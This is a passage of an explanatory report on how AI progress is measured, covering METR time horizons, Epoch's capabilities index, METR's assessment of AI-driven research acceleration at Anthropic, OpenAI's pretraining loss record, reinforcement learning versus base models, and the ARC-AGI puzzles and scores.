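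METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and p is the model's chance of success. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A larger β means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long a person would take, and the model may need much less time.

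For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. With natural logarithms, β is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve predicts about a 30 per cent chance of success on a 20-hour task, and 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure extrapolates far beyond the two results, but it shows why a "five-hour horizon" does not mean the model should be left alone for five hours.

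Epoch AI, a research organisation, starts from benchmarks that already exist. Its Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. If s is a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, then

log(s / (1 − s)) = a (C − D)

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all these numbers together. Two models with no test in common can still get comparable scores, provided that other models link their tests.

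Raw scores may need a correction for guessing. In its analysis of one benchmark, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by one minus that rate. With four options per question, a raw score of 40 per cent would become (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20 per cent.

| Model | Date | METR 50 per cent horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
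| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks. The two later ones come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in its original study. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with a rise of more than 200-fold.

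The index values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The score has risen at roughly that rate since, gaining 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks because the set has too few tasks of that length, and a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate a great deal. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

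Epoch's index becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. On a test of 50 questions, one faulty question is the difference between 98 and 100 per cent. The formula turns 98 per cent into a finite level of ability, but 100 per cent into an infinite one. The ranking of the best models therefore depends on the few tests where their scores are still well short of full marks.

A point on the index also has no meaning outside it. Adding 50 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch has to choose where zero is. It also has to choose how large a point should be. No score marks the level of general AI, so GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 doesn't show what fraction of the remaining distance it has covered.

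Time horizons are measured in familiar units, but a logarithmic chart shows the step from one hour to two hours as the same size as the step from one year to two years. No one knows whether those steps are equally hard, or what time horizon a general AI would need.

### Measurable tasks and messy work

Researchers can only build an ordinary benchmark from tasks they can grade. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the training software has to check whether each attempt succeeded. Benchmarks therefore over-represent the tasks that are easiest to train models on. High scores can mislead for other reasons too. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but, as Second Thoughts notes, were still useless for most tasks.

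METR's main chart covers only software work. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox still considers it important, partly because METR has since found exponential growth elsewhere. But answering the objection to the chart's narrow scope would require testing tasks on which success is a matter of judgement, not just another subject with clear answers.

In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in 2026, but finding out whether it is closing would take a series of such tests over several years.

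Naam notes that, among the models METR tested, the 80 per cent time horizon doubled for about every five points on Epoch's index. Benjamin Todd extended this kind of relationship and estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam disputes such forecasts with data on work inside AI companies, which give an 80 per cent horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his allowance for unclear requests and broken tools. He calculates that horizons based on the index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

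Part of this difference arises because METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four could easily come from vague instructions and unfamiliar code.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him on reliability but not on everything. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

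Fitting METR's type of curve to the results, with three and six hours as the middle of these ranges, gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from just under an hour to about 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. This is a rough calculation from four percentages, though the 17 minutes is close to Naam's figure. It suggests that the agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

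Success also depended on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

Public benchmarks leave out unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models, records of training and compute, and employee surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. They did not use the unreleased models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

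Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the central measurement, rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team also judged, after looking at other evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

Much of the case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, which finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic report, on its Haiku 5.5 model, had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to data from newer models. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same, as the blogger Zvi, in *AI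 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

The confidence interval also leaves out a large source of doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling) when METR changes its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the scale has no natural unit. A model that starts to solve the hardest tasks has improved enormously if those tasks are far apart in difficulty, but only a little if they are close together.

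The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make later progress look more impressive by comparison. Naam thinks much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, a figure that appears in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but the estimate was subjective and very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other ordinary causes remain possible. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change.

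In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates of their own gains, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR's own trials are a good reason for caution. Experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI of early 2025. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same programmers took 18 per cent less time with newer AI, while new recruits took 4 per cent less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included zero. The true gain may be larger, because the experiment lost some of the programmers and tasks that AI may help most.

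AI still mainly assisted with work at Anthropic. METR concluded that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of model training entirely on its own, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

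Anthropic's public estimates had been more cautious. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x, while a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Zvi. Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling in either public report, but METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is compatible with both figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

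Outsiders cannot settle the difference, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the secrecy leaves the public with an uncertain benchmark trend and METR's judgement of evidence that the public cannot examine.

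## OpenAI's record of next-token prediction, from GPT-3.5 to 2026

Benchmarks usually test a finished system, so a higher score doesn't show which stage of training produced the gain. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of the first stage alone, showing how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict text they were not trained on. This record is the best available test of the purest form of the sufficiency claim, that a network which keeps getting better at prediction will eventually have all the abilities general AI needs.

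### Log-perplexity and its floor

Log-perplexity is a model's average surprise per token of unseen text, where surprise is −log p and p is the probability the model gave that token. OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a program probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. Its surprise is 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, an average of 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to that average, about 2.1, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

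A better predictor is also a better compressor, because arithmetic coding can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. But *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites Claude Shannon's theorem that the average number of bits cannot fall below the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. For example, a programmer might choose arbitrarily between "total" and "sum" as a variable name, and no amount of training will let a network reliably predict the choice.

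In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for how prediction improves with scale, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the log-perplexity on new text, which researchers also call the loss. N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data.

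Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would take about 100 times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower it only to 1.75, about half the previous improvement.

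The floor is hard to estimate because nobody can train a model that gets close to it. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024, they got a floor of 1.82. The difference from the original estimate is about as large as the gain from the first hundredfold increase in compute. These values can't be compared with OpenAI's, which come from different text and tokens.

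### The values OpenAI published

OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November 2026. He describes AI development as two steps, in which a developer trains a very large predictor, then uses prompting, further training or reinforcement learning to "elicit" abilities the predictor already has. If he is right, progress in prediction is the main thing to watch, and he wants AI companies to use it to set common limits on development.

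OpenAI tests every model on the same snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). The table combines Pachocki's values with one from Microsoft, which ran its own base model on OpenAI's data. Each perplexity is e raised to the value in the second column.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
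|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chains of reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | – |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences add up because they apply to every token. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would shrink a compressed file by about 16 per cent. For a program of 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the actual text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher.

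Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either. Like Epoch's index, the scale has no mark for general AI. A model at 0.76 is better than one at 0.91, but nobody knows whether general AI would need 0.7, 0.5 or a value below the floor.

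He also lists four limits of the measure, and Mint's *Explained* reproduces the list. Companies use different test data and training data, so their values are hard to compare. Predicting the next token is not a task anyone cares about in itself. The measure leaves out progress made after pretraining. For example, writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on OpenAI's code.

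How much of the possible improvement the record shows depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 covered about half of it. If the floor is 0.3, it covered about a quarter. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor but thinks smaller falls there will bring larger gains in intelligence. That's plausible, since models learn the easy patterns first and the last ones may require understanding what a program is for. However, it also makes his theory harder to test, because both a fast fall and a slow one would count as rapid progress.

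The link between prediction and ability has some independent support. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared public language models and found that their average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as they compressed text better. The line can't stay straight over a wide range, because benchmark scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Nearly everything about AI models improves over time, as thezvi points out, so a correlation between loss and mathematical ability doesn't show that one caused the other.

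### Why the fall became steeper in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI published values for 13 models, so the second line depends on only a few of them. The fit leaves out an unreleased model that OpenAI also put on its chart.

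The decline behind the first line was uneven. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. As thezvi notes, there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The record is therefore closer to one drop, a long flat stretch and a second drop than to two steady trends.

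The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. In a small set, a few unusual files can noticeably affect the average. But OpenAI tests every model on the same files, so an unusual selection would affect all the models, and it would produce the bend only if it favoured the 2026 models in particular.

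A more specific worry is the change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. The computer-vision researcher John Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to change perplexity, and that perplexities from different vocabularies aren't comparable.

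For example, a model with a loss of 0.91 on a file of 1,000 tokens has a total surprise of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total surprise of 910, but its average rises to 0.96. To keep the average at 0.91, the model would have to lower its total surprise by 5 per cent. So the new tokenizer may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It can't explain the 2026 fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes in the file, instead of the number of tokens, would avoid the problem. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested that companies report their results this way.

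The choice of test data could matter more than the tokenizer. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code, because a single average over mixed data can conceal differences between kinds of text. OpenAI's test covers only one narrow domain of code. A company that trained a model on more code and less of everything else would probably lower its loss on this test, even if the model became no better at history or law. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from work on how much code to include. OpenAI has not published losses for the same 13 models on books, scientific papers and conversations, which would show how much of the fall in loss is specific to code.

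Microsoft's result is modest evidence against the most damaging version of this worry, that OpenAI's test code, or very similar code, had leaked into OpenAI's training data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 with the same tokenizer, which Suleyman said was roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If leaked code explained most of OpenAI's gains, another company's model would probably have scored much worse, though Microsoft could still have made the same shift towards code.

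It is uncertain whether the fall is real, but according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the company's research. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar explanation and thinks METR should have included it as the default hypothesis. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of compute kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated improvements and extra compute at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as bringing together two years of research.

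The dates fit this explanation, since gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four. If it is right, the long-run rate lies between METR's two slopes, because part of the 2026 fall is progress that would otherwise have come in 2024 and 2025. The fall should slow when the backlog runs out. If AI-driven research is a growing part of the cause, the fall should continue at the same rate or become steeper. Another year of measurements would help decide between the two explanations.

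The loss cannot keep falling by 0.156 a year for long. Starting from 0.76, it would reach zero in just under five years, which would require a model to predict every token of a programmer's work with certainty.

### Had pretraining stalled?

In November 2025, three months before the bend in METR's chart, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and was over. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He said the field was returning to an "age of research", only with bigger computers. He argued that the data for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do.

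The scaling law gives some support to both reasons. Increasing compute a hundredfold beyond Chinchilla's, and then a hundredfold again, would require 140 trillion training tokens, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was around 300 trillion. The second increase would also reduce loss by less than the first.

OpenAI's record partly supports the claim that pretraining had stalled. Apart from GPT-4.5, its releases from 2023 to late 2025 were hardly better at prediction than GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, and by thezvi's reading of the chart, it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which appeared more than a year later. This fits the scaling law, under which larger models predict better. But GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI soon withdrew it from its service for software developers. Pretraining in this period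 seems to have stalled more because of the cost of running larger models than because scaling had stopped working.

The drop in 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining could produce no further gains. Raschka, who argued the previous year that pretraining was "not plateauing" but merely boring, sees the figures as confirmation. The drop is weaker evidence against Sutskever's own position, because he predicted that progress would depend on new ideas, and OpenAI credits research as well as compute.

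To separate the two, Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models fall on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, more compute is enough to explain the improvement. If they fall below it, OpenAI has found methods that get more from the same compute. The difference matters for forecasts because compute is Armstrong and Sotala's "grind", which a company can plan by ordering chips for 2028, while new methods are at least partly "insight", which it can't schedule.

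A large fall in loss need not mean an equally large gain in ability. On Epoch AI's index, scores rose from 147.06 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 155.07 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, or about 12 points a year during the flat stretch. They then rose to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's scores are uncertain by about two points in either direction, and the index may understate gains among models that get nearly everything right. Still, the loss fell seven times as fast in the second period as in the first, while the index rose only about a third faster.

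In *AI #197*, thezvi found OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it fits Pachocki's concession that lower loss doesn't correspond to any particular task.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the best OpenAI score on Epoch's index rose by 29 points, a large gain, while the models' next-token loss barely changed. Most of that gain must have come from something other than better prediction, and the obvious candidate is reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning.

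The timing supports this. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when developers began using more RL, letting models generate reasoning tokens and using more compute for each answer. These changes came within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch's four measures, based on an unusual set of coding problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and could not use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL had not focused on such conditions.

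In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why one shouldn't conclude that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later, rather than attribute its acceleration to coding agents, as many people do.

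All of this is consistent with Pachocki's view that RL brings out abilities that pretraining created. Scores should improve after RL whether it brings out existing abilities or adds new ones. The two views differ on whether the base model could already have found the answers if it had tried often enough.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

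pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, they collect n attempts, count the correct ones (c), and calculate the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and a harder one 1 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, so the model appears far better. With 256 attempts, the base model nearly always solves the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, for an average of 96 per cent. The RL-trained model averages only 50 per cent, because RL made it more reliable on the first problem but unable to solve the second.

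Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained ones could, and they already gave high probability to the reasoning that RL reinforced.

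Part of the base models' success could be luck. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), however, counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was correct too, and found that the RL-trained model stayed ahead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and its mistakes could have affected the comparison.

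Another objection is that the RL in these experiments was too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Long RL runs often fail because the model settles on a few kinds of answer and stops exploring. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had not solved in any attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some tasks the original was already good at, the extra training added little when the models were allowed many attempts per problem.

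This is good evidence that RL can go beyond the model it starts from, but weaker evidence that it can go beyond pretraining, because the starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RL. Yue and colleagues had found that learning from another model in this way can give a model new abilities. Both experiments used models far smaller than OpenAI's and far less RL than companies now use, so neither shows what happens at the largest scale.

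RL cannot reward an answer that the model never produces, which limits what it can do directly. But a solution may consist of many steps, each of which the model sometimes gets right. If a base model takes the right step 30 per cent of the time, it completes a ten-step solution about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, it completes the same solution about one time in three.

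Pachocki could fairly say that every step was already in the base model. But no experiment with a few hundred attempts would have found the whole solution there, and nobody could have used the base model to get it. It makes more sense to count this as a new ability when measuring how close an LLM is to general AI. The purest form of the sufficiency claim looks too strong, because OpenAI needed RL for most of its progress between 2023 and 2025. A broader version, in which prediction supplies the steps and RL teaches the model to combine them, fits the record much better, though it depends on pretraining having supplied every step a problem needs.

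## The ARC-AGI puzzles and the kinds of system tried on them

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning rather than text prediction, which is what OpenAI's record shows. In 2024 he called LLMs a dead end on the way to general AI. Systems built on LLMs have since solved nearly all of the puzzles. Researchers have also tried much smaller systems that contain no language model, so the scores are evidence about other routes to general AI too.

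### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet set out his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data. What matters is how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For a single task, his measure is roughly

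(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of this over many tasks, with more weight on tasks that people value. Priors are the useful information a system has at the start, and experience is the useful information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the system must still work out, given its priors and the simplest program that handled its practice examples. If that program also handles every later case, the difficulty is zero and success is not evidence of intelligence.

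Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task equally difficult for both. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, and the other has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7. The first scores four times as high because it needed a quarter of the information. Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the solution, and no general method can find that length. So nobody can calculate the score for a real system, and the puzzles are a practical substitute.

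Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one more input grid. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and draw the missing output. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers. Here is a small puzzle based on one in Chollet's paper, where 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1      Example 2      Test

2 0 0 0 1      0 1 0          0 0 0 0 0
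0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0          1 0 0 0 2
               0 0 0
               0 2 0

becomes        becomes        becomes

0 0 0 2 1      0 1 0              ?
0 0 0 0 0      0 2 0
               0 0 0
               0 0 0
```

The first example fits both "move red three cells to the right" and "move red towards blue until they touch". In the second example, red moves two cells up, which rules out the first rule. In the test, red should therefore move left, and the second row becomes 1 2 0 0 0. A program could also fit both examples by memorising them, with a rule such as "if the grid is five cells wide, move red three cells right; otherwise move it two cells up", but it would fail the test.

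The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Children have this knowledge by about age four. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits how much experience a solver can get from it. Guessing is impractical because a typical grid has 90 cells and ten possible colours, so there are 10⁹⁰ possible answers of that size alone.

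Like LeCun, Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised, but he concludes that researchers should still measure machines against it because human tasks are the only ones they know how to assess. He called his hopes for the test highly speculative and compared them with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress at chess would lead to broader abilities. Aguilera Briones raises the same worry, that the test may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

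### Three versions in seven years

AI made little progress for almost five years on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition to solve them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the winning program solved about 20 per cent. The program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. According to a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), performance then stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. Larger LLMs did little better than smaller ones, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent.

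In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent at about $20 a puzzle, as Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. With 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5 per cent, which would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle at the same price per unit of compute. OpenAI had trained this preview of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 scored 53 per cent at its medium setting.

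Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had started the ARC Prize Foundation, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required more steps, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol means within the puzzle. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. The reasoning models available that May scored about 3 per cent.

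| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Brute-force program search | About 20% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | – | About $20 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times the compute | 87.5% | – | Perhaps $3,400 |
| May 2025 | Leading reasoning models | – | About 3% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, a small trained model | – | 24% | $0.20 |
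| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | – | 54% | $31 |
| January 2026 | Johan Land's system | 94.5% | 72.9% | $11 and $39 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | – |

The late-2025 figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the Claude Opus 5 scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. For comparison, two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people.

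ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to try actions, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers check that a player choosing actions at random solves each level, except the easy first one, less than once in 10,000 attempts.

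Solving a level is not enough for full marks. If a person needs h actions and the AI needs a, the AI scores

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that completes only the opening level as efficiently as a person earns 1/15 of the marks, or 6.7 per cent. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for as long as its budget allows.

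The best model at the launch scored far less than that.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Progress was slow at first. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent. He expected someone to reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued, and he was roughly right.

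A typical person might fail a fair number of the games, because a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. Many games did better than this, with six or more people completing them. The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, and Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90 per cent.

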